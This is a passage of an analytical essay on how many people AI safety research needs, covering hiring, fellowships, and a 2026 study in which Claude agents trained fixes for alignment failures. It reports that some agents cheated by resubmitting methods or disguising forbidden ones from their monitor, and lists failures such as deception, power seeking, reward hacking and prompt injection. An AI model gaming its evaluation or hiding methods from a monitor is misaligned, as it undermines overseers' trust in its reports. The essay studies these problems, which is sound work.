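McAleese doubted that the field needs enormous numbers. Replying to a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he noted that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one, Isaac Newton. He thought four other projects were closer to AI safety, because each was recent, technical and focused on a specific challenge:

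- The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, had about 3,000 researchers.
- The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine of 2020 had about 2,000, with another 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics.
- ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, has about 2,000 engineers and scientists.
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators around the world.

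McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got the figures from ChatGPT with web search and did not say he had checked them with the projects, so they are only rough. ITER is also still under construction, and the vaccine drew on decades of earlier research by people not included in the count.

Even if the figures are right, they support expanding the field more than leaving it alone. The smallest of the four projects had more than three times as many researchers as the 604 on McAleese's technical list. AI safety is already comparable in size to these projects only if the 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand" is closer to the truth, and that estimate includes people who aren't researchers.

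The genome project was also easier to organise. Researchers could divide the genome among about 20 centres and measure how much was left to do, and the genome did not change while they worked. Alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, so they can't divide the work as neatly. This makes having a few thousand researchers less reassuring, but it also makes it less certain that adding several thousand more would solve the problem.

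Headcount matters less when researchers can copy a method. Training on human ratings began with a small group, and the leading developers now use some version of it. A safety technique that ten people develop in a year can protect every model whose developer adopts it. But capability techniques spread the same way, so a small capability team can also have a very large effect.

Some engineers do safety work without the title, such as those who maintain the monitors that check Anthropic's agents, so counting only safety researchers overstates the shortage. But these engineers mostly protect current systems and are less likely to fill the gaps in research on future ones.

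### Whether faster hiring would help

One reader answered McAleese that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. This is sensible if extra people only cost money, but they also take up the time of the researchers who train them.

An unpublished estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish safety research programmes in 2026. If a fellowship lasts three months, between 500 and 625 fellows are in training at any moment, about one for each person on McAleese's technical list. If each fellow needs five hours of supervision a week, supervising them all takes the equivalent of 63 to 78 people working full-time, more than a tenth of the number on that list. Only experienced researchers can supervise well, and they are also the people whose own research the field most needs.

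Training safety researchers can still be worthwhile. Chen Yueh-Han led a prominent 2026 study of automated alignment research as a fellow at Anthropic, with a co-author on the company's staff. But one success does not show how many fellows go on to do useful research, and disappointing fellowships get less attention. A better test would follow everyone who finished a programme and compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

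Early safety research does the most good in Gan's model, so an expert who spends this year teaching gives up some of that research in return for more researchers later. This makes sense if dangerous systems are ten years away, but not if they are two years away and a newcomer needs most of that time to become productive.

### When safety research speeds up capability

Hiring more safety researchers could make matters worse if their work helps companies build stronger AI. Critics make this complaint about training on human ratings, which made chatbots easier to sell.

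Safety research can also speed up development without making any single model smarter. In August 2026, according to Raj, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time. A company would be reluctant to let so many agents change its code without monitors, so building a better monitor also makes it easier for the company to run more agents.

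A defender of the monitor can answer that Anthropic might have run the agents anyway, with less protection. Giving up all safety research with commercial value would leave that research to people who care less about the danger.

A project can also speed up capability and still be worthwhile if it advances safety more. For example, a project that advanced safety by three units and capability by one would narrow the gap between them by two. But nobody can measure real projects in such units, and a careless rival could copy the part that improves the product and ignore the rest.

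The objection is therefore strongest against work that directly improves products, such as training models on human feedback. It is much weaker against research on whether a model is hiding its aims, or tests of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, because such work does little to make a model more useful.

### The August study of automated researchers

AI itself may soon supply much of the labour for safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help alignment researchers as much as they already helped to develop new models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour that other researchers could already measure.

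| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
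| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, which was also Claude. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to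 read before starting again. The rules barred agents from training models on the benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers.

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 80, 80 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, and disqualified any method that clearly made one of these worse.

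Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the agents chose for further testing nearly always reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a method for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

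### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored by the same rules. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

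Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test their ideas and use the scores to improve them, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

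The results for deception show how easily the comparison can mislead. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the second figure is the average of six people's proposals. It also reports that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. That proposal, which was made without any trial runs, must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

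Other human ideas did badly. On three of the seven failures, none of these ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero, although their inventors had published on such problems. Few research ideas work the first time, so this is weak evidence of the researchers' ability. But it suggests that a chip and quick feedback can sometimes help a researcher more than another colleague would.

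The agents were also cheap. Using the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not including the chips on which they trained the small models. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating. However, the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

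In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The comparison is tilted in Sonnet 5's favour because it worked directly on the ten failures that determined the score, while Anthropic presumably had many other aims in its production training.

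Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure, and there are no benchmarks for failures that have not yet appeared.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that harder problems may be dangerous to automate because much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are difficult to judge. AI agents could make a systematic mistake that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and produce a convincing argument that a new model is safe. The company would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

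### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic already uses Claude for much of its research and development. It rates the work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

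Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models.

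These are Anthropic's own ratings, and they measure who does the work rather than how fast it goes. A task that Claude leads may take as long as before if the person supervising it is busy. METR came closer to measuring speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

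Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by how much.

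### Chips and human judgement

When agents do the research, the size of a company's research workforce depends partly on how many chips it gives them. In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety received about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research and development. If safety had the same share of the 30,000 agents, about 3,600 would be working on it at any time, six times the number of people on McAleese's technical list. An agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and the agents may not be divided the way the compute is. But a company could double the number of safety agents in a week by reassigning chips, while a new researcher takes years to train.

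How a company divides its compute may therefore become a better measure of its safety effort than how it divides its staff. This measure is still imperfect, because some safety research, such as the August experiments, needs little compute. Running 150 methods for half an hour each would take only 75 hours on one chip.

Chen and colleagues expect harder safety problems to need more researchers. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would have to run many long trials to find out whether a fix worked. Capability researchers often get quicker feedback, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly as a result.

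People remain a limit as well. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a faster part speeds up the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

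overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose AI makes the tasks it can do ten times faster. If it can do 90 per cent of capability research, that research goes 5.3 times as fast. If it can do only 60 per cent of safety research, because people still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the results, safety research goes 2.2 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but work that is hard to judge would speed up less for this reason. Removing the bottleneck would require more people who can check the AI's work, not more AI agents, so a shortage of experienced safety researchers could matter more after automation than before it.

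Safety could fall further behind even if automation helped both kinds of research equally. Suppose safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances at half the speed of capability research. If automation doubles both speeds, the gap between them grows twice as fast. If capability research doubled its speed, safety research would have to triple its own to keep the gap from growing faster than before.
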